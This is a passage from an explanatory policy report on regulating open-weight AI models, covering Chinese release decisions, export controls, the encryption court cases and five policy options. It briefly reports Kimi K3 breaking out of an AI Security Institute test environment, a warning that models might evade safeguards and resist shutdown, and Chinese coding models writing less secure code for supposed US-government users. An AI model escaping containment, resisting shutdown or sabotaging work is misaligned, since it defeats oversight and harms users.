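Other Chinese developers changed their releases before DeepSeek announced its policy. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a level "where it's actually possible to do harm". Moonshot had a more specific reason for concern, because Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, though it didn't try to attack other companies' websites.

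Before publishing GLM-5.3's weights in August, Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems, rather than relying on reducing the model's abilities. This gives defenders time to fix the weaknesses, but the model remains just as useful for finding others.

Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights, so customers can use it only through a hosted service. It had also withheld the weights of the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6, but then published those of the largest Qwen 3.8 models. In early December it released the weights of a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B. Alibaba seems to decide model by model whether to publish weights.

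Ding and Anderson connect the cuts in hacking ability with the government's draft, which would ban exports of some AI attack tools. Tencent released Hy4 only a few weeks after the draft appeared, but the commerce ministry says it consulted major companies beforehand, so developers may already have known about the proposed ban. Whatever they thought about safety, they had a legal reason to keep officials from classifying their models as attack tools.

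### Safety, leverage and revenue

The commerce ministry gave safety as its first reason for the AI controls. It warned that criminals or other non-state groups could use AI to attack infrastructure and government systems. Chinese systems are as exposed as any others to attacks using a freely available model. In September a Chinese standards committee had also warned that the most powerful models might get round their safeguards and resist being switched off. DeepSeek also had a reputation to repair after the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave it a failing grade in July, along with the American company xAI and the French company Mistral.

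This explains the prohibition on attack tools and DeepSeek's separate test for downloads fairly well, but not the rest of the draft. The draft restricts models for being large or highly ranked, whether or not they are dangerous, and then promises automatic licences to developers who publish them. It also covers chip design and solar panels.

China's desire for leverage over other countries explains more of the restrictions. ChinaTalk describes the catalogue as a list of technologies that other countries depend on China for, such as those used to process rare earths and make batteries. The government added algorithms to it in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. The duty to register changes of ownership follows the case of Manus, a Chinese AI startup that moved to Singapore and agreed to a takeover by Meta.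 The Chinese government forced the companies to reverse the deal. Global Times' *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* defends the controls as a response to American investment rules that it says have pushed Chinese companies to move abroad. The ministry says the controls don't target any country.

Open models are hard to use as leverage, however, because the government can only threaten to withhold future releases. An automatic licence preserves that option and places little burden on developers, which may be why the draft promises one instead of exempting new open releases.

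Revenue is the most likely explanation for Alibaba's decisions. Webster notes that a closed model can bring customers to the company's large cloud business, and Alibaba was already keeping some flagship models closed before the government published its draft. The draft does not place export controls on hosted services, so a company that closes its best model can still sell access to it worldwide.

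These motives can lead to the same decision. If DeepSeek withholds the weights of its first L3 model and sells access through its API, it will limit access to a dangerous model and protect a valuable product from competing hosts. The safety analysis would help outsiders tell which motive led to the decision, but DeepSeek has not promised to publish it.

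## Can a restriction work on files that anyone can copy?

DeepSeek's policy applies while the company holds the only copy of a model. After it publishes the weights, neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government can take back the copies. The United States faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when it tried to stop encryption software from leaving the country.

### Encryption in the 1990s

An encryption program scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The American government classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting e-mail, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had printed PGP's source code as a book,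 which anyone could lawfully send overseas. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the government whether he could publish an encryption method he called Snuffle. According to Quimbee's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, he was told he needed a licence for both the code and the paper describing the method. He sued and won in the Ninth Circuit in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). Two of the three judges held that the rules were a prior restraint, meaning that people had to get official permission before speaking. Officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse, and applicants had no guarantee of a prompt decision or review by a judge.

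Bernstein's victory didn't become a binding precedent. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the Commerce Department relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. People who published encryption source code then generally only had to send the government a copy or a web address.

Peter Junger, a law professor, brought a similar case. Officials let him export a printed book chapter containing encryption code but required a licence for the same text in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but it sent the case back to a lower court without striking down the rules. Linux Today's *Source Code is Protected under the First Amendment* quotes the chief judge's warning that national security "can outweigh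 the interests of protected speech".

Opponents of restrictions on AI often cite this history. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* describes a cycle in which officials notice a misuse, treat the technology itself as the threat and try to ban it too early. But the encryption controls failed largely because one person could write a strong encryption program and any home computer could run it. Only a few companies can train a leading AI model, so a government knows whom to approach before a release. Encryption also mainly protects the people who use it, whereas a model that can break into computers is directly useful for attacks.

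### Are weights speech?

Judge Betty Fletcher, who wrote the *Bernstein* opinion, compared source code to a mathematician's equations. She described Bernstein's code as "text intended for human understanding, albeit in a specialized language" and distinguished it from code that only machines read (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*). This reasoning is hard to extend to weights, because nobody can read the ideas in Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion numbers. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

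A developer could reply that researchers publish weights so that others can check and extend their work, and that a language model's main product is text. Mark and Scher themselves think a rule restricting open releases would be a prior restraint. But even if weights are speech, the government may be able to regulate what they do. In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted the program's function.

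No court has decided whether model weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections whether or not they are. Judging by *Bernstein*, these protections would include clear criteria, a deadline for officials and quick access to a judge. The unpublished White House testing framework would fall short of that standard if it became compulsory.

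### The exclusion for published material

American export rules generally don't apply to "published" software, meaning software that its owner has made available to the public without restricting further distribution. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Biden administration's rule on exporting model weights, therefore covered only certain advanced closed models. The Commerce Department formally rescinded that rule in November 2026, but the exclusion for published material remains.

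The department could narrow the exclusion because it is part of a regulation. It did this for encryption in the 1990s, so Junger needed a licence to export an electronic text but not a printed one. A similar change for weights would require developers to get permission before publishing them, and developers would probably challenge it as Bernstein did. Just Security adds that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their customers are, which would destroy the core of open access.

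Closed models have no such protection, so the Commerce Department could suspend Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. On 12 June, it told Anthropic that the company needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the order came in an unpublished letter. According to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order. GLM-5.2 is an open model, so the government could not have it switched off with a similar letter.

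Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints.

### From the chip to the user

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. A government could aim its rules at several people between a model's training and its use.

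A restriction could start with the companies that supply computing power. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's commentary *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) considers computing power the only realistically enforceable point of control, because chips are scarce and physically traceable while copying software costs almost nothing. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they apparently could rent them in other countries. In the Hindustan Times article *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Fedasiuk, citing the White House, says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on servers in Thailand.

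In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this route. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule puts duties on chip suppliers and on the data centres that hold the chips, including foreign ones. It takes effect on publication in the Federal Register. Companies may challenge it, since the department used to advise that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, but Cremean (2026) expects courts to uphold agencies' decisions about exports.

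Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that chips will remain a permanent chokepoint, because developers are adapting their methods and a grey market is growing quickly. Chip controls are indiscriminate, slowing the development of a Chinese model for diagnosing disease as much as one for hacking. They also don't affect model weights that are already online.

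The developer has the most control just before release, when it can still test the model, change it or keep it private. American law applies directly to Meta at that point, but it affects Moonshot only indirectly, for example through conditions on doing business in the United States.

After release, most people download weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on rented computers. MacCarthy points out that a ban could reach Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are all subject to American law. Hugging Face could take down a dangerous model and the altered versions of it. But anyone who already had a copy could put it on a foreign site or pass it on directly. Even Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, takes only about 35 hours to download over a 100-megabit connection.

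Running a model as large as K3 usually means renting chips, so cloud companies could help enforce a restriction by refusing to offer a banned model as a service. But if a customer rents bare machines, the cloud company normally doesn't see which model is running on them. Requiring cloud companies to check would weaken the privacy that leads many businesses to choose open weights, and it would miss the smaller models that run on a laptop.

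Businesses are easier to regulate than criminals because they sign contracts, keep records and have something to lose. The DeepSeek order relies on this by requiring contractors to search their own products. Officials can hardly supervise individuals who run a model offline, and usually learn of them only if they commit another offence.

### Five policies compared

| Policy | Does it stop a determined criminal? | What does it cost a lawful user? | Who gains commercially? | Does it need international agreement? |
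|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban by country of origin | No, since other models remain | Higher prices and less choice | Closed American developers | No, but copies circulate elsewhere |
| Mandatory testing before release | Only if every capable developer complies | Delay, and the loss of models that fail | Large developers, unless small models are exempt | Yes |
| Staged release | No, but defenders get time to prepare | A wait, with hosted access at first | The developer, which can sell that access | Yes, if competitors would otherwise publish sooner |
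| Liability | No, but developers may withhold a dangerous model | Fewer releases | Companies that can afford insurance | Yes, to collect from foreign developers |
| Punishing harmful conduct only | It deters people whom the police can catch | Nothing | Open developers, hosts and chipmakers | Yes, to pursue offenders abroad |

### Banning models by country of origin

In the statement that Anthropic published in July, Amodei argues that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would address neither of his main worries. Legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks, and the Chinese army could use a model whether or not Americans were allowed to download it.

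A restriction would mostly harm lawful users. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* reports that open models, some of them Chinese, already handle about a quarter of AT&T's AI use, and that the company expects that share to reach 80%. Brookings compares a ban with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices and reduced choice in the United States while Chinese makers came to dominate other markets.

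A ban would also be hard to define. The Atlantic Council commentary asks how it would apply to a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or to a derivative hosted in Europe.

Rules based on a model's origin make more sense against sabotage than against crime. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that the consulting firm Booz Allen tested four Chinese coding models, and three wrote less secure code when told that the user worked for the American government. The institute adds that there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor. These results are a good reason to keep the models off government systems, but a much weaker reason to stop Airbnb from using Qwen.

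### Testing every capable model before release

Amodei's main proposal against misuse is mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for hacking, biological and alignment risks. An alignment risk is the danger that a model will act against the intentions of the people responsible for it. He argues that nobody needs to decide in advance whether open models are more dangerous, because testing should make that clear. Tests of closed models can also give early warning about open ones. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration observed in 2024 that the capabilities of closed models are a good guide to what open models will be able to do later.

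Critics object that large companies can afford compulsory tests more easily than small open-source teams can. The Hindustan Times opinion article *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* argues that Amodei's remedies favour whoever already owns the computing power. Amodei would address this by exempting less capable models entirely, including those from startups and universities. Mishcon de Reya calls this the right structure, but does not want AI companies alone to set the capability threshold.

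The exemption would protect a university with a modest model but not a small company with a powerful one. That seems right if the purpose is to prevent harm, since a developer's small size doesn't make its model safer. A small company may also be able to afford the necessary tests. Thinking Machines, a startup, had four outside organisations test its Inkling model before it published the weights in 2026. Its staff also trained versions that complied with harmful requests, and found that these were no more dangerous than existing open models. But Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion in its first funding round, so its example is weak evidence that poorer developers could afford such tests.

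Altered models would need a separate rule. If every fine-tuned version had to pass a new test, the archive that translates testimony probably couldn't afford to change its model. The European Union's computing threshold for altered models would exempt the archive, but it would also exempt the fine-tuning that strips out safeguards, which takes little computing. The test of the original model would therefore have to measure what the model can do without its safeguards.

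MacCarthy wants to outlaw models that fail tests, because the tests achieve little if developers may publish those models anyway. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives his opponents' slogan as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". MacCarthy replies that people said the same about guns, and that governments ban guns and child abuse images even though some criminals still get them. Under a ban, dangerous models would circulate only illegally, and ordinary companies and users would avoid them.

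His argument is persuasive about casual offenders, many of whom would give up if a quick search didn't turn up an altered model. It is weaker about groups like Vapor Panda, which used ARTEX after its developer had withdrawn it. Guns also differ from models because smugglers must deliver each gun separately, while one surviving copy of a model can supply everyone.

An American law would not stop a Chinese company from publishing in China. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, including China, and thinks some cooperation is possible because AI-made biological weapons threaten China too. MacCarthy notes that the two governments already work together against child abuse networks and online scam centres. He would allow models into the American market only if they complied with American safety rules, which would give China a reason to negotiate. Exclusion from that market would put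 limited pressure on companies that give their weights away, though they would still lose American customers for their hosted services.

### Delayed and staged release

In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model over fears of misuse, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). OpenAI published the weights about nine months later. Özcan and colleagues propose a more systematic approach, with several levels of openness that depend on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety.

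Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how a staged release might work. The developer first offers the model to a limited group through a monitored service, then opens the service to the public. It can also let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's machines, and it keeps the usual controls of a hosted service throughout. Defenders can use the model early to find and fix weaknesses, while selected safety researchers examine the weights. The developer publishes the weights only if the evidence supports it, and may never do so. Thinking Machines has yet to decide what evidence should justify each step.

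A delay is most useful when defenders can use the extra time, so it helps more against hacking than against a new biological virus. The benefit also ends when somebody else publishes an equally capable model. The Manhattan Institute cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the best open Chinese models are four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking tasks. If an American developer waited a year before publishing a leading model, the last five to eight months would probably help defenders very little.

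The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, wants to use scheduled releases to get more open models published. The leading American AI companies have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. The institute proposes that companies claiming this protection should have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each version has passed an independent risk evaluation.

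The institute argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are occasional and impossible to plan around. It admits that few models would be suitable, because each would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the companies' intellectual property.

Users would benefit because the original developer would have to publish its next version, which copyleft has never required. But the duty would apply only to companies that wanted the antitrust protection enough to accept it, and they would have a reason to publish the weakest version that met the terms. Smaller competitors might also distrust any arrangement that let the largest companies cooperate more closely.

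### Making developers or deployers pay

If a company publishes a powerful model and someone later uses it in a large attack, a court might find the company negligent, though Mishcon de Reya says there is no precedent for this. Open licences usually disclaim liability, but a disclaimer binds only people who accept the licence. A hospital that hackers had shut down could still try to sue the company.

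Dries Buytaert, who founded the website-building software Drupal, proposes in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that developers be responsible for testing and release, hosting sites for accurate information about a model's origin and files, and users for deliberate misuse. Companies that build a model into a product would be responsible for what they let it do. For example, if a company lets a model delete articles without anyone's approval, the company would be responsible for a mistaken deletion, not the model's developer. He compares this with road safety, where carmakers must meet standards, drivers need licences, and in many states a bar can be liable for serving someone who is visibly drunk.

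Liability works best against companies that deploy models, because they have customers and assets in the country where the harm occurs. A victim would find it much harder to collect from a developer in Beijing or from an anonymous person who had stripped out a model's safeguards. The damage from a biological attack could also exceed everything a developer owned, so even a developer that was sure to be held liable might not be careful enough. Large companies can buy insurance against ordinary claims, but a volunteer who shares a fine-tuned model probably can't.

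### Punishing only harmful conduct

The Atlantic Council commentary advises regulators and prosecutors to focus on "conduct, not code". They would pursue people who use false credentials or steal trade secrets. Everyone else would remain free to run any published model, and police already know how to investigate fraud and hacking.

Punishment does little to deter hackers whose own government protects them, or someone who is ready to die in a biological attack.

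Buytaert shares the commentary's preference for openness but would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that publishing the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than it already is, and that blocking publication would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model made catastrophic harm that much easier, though he thought one eventually would.

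A government acting alone would struggle to meet his other condition. If the United States blocked a dangerous American model and a Chinese company published an equally dangerous one a month later, the block would achieve almost nothing. China would face the same difficulty with an American release, so both governments have a reason to agree on a common limit before either country's developers reach it.
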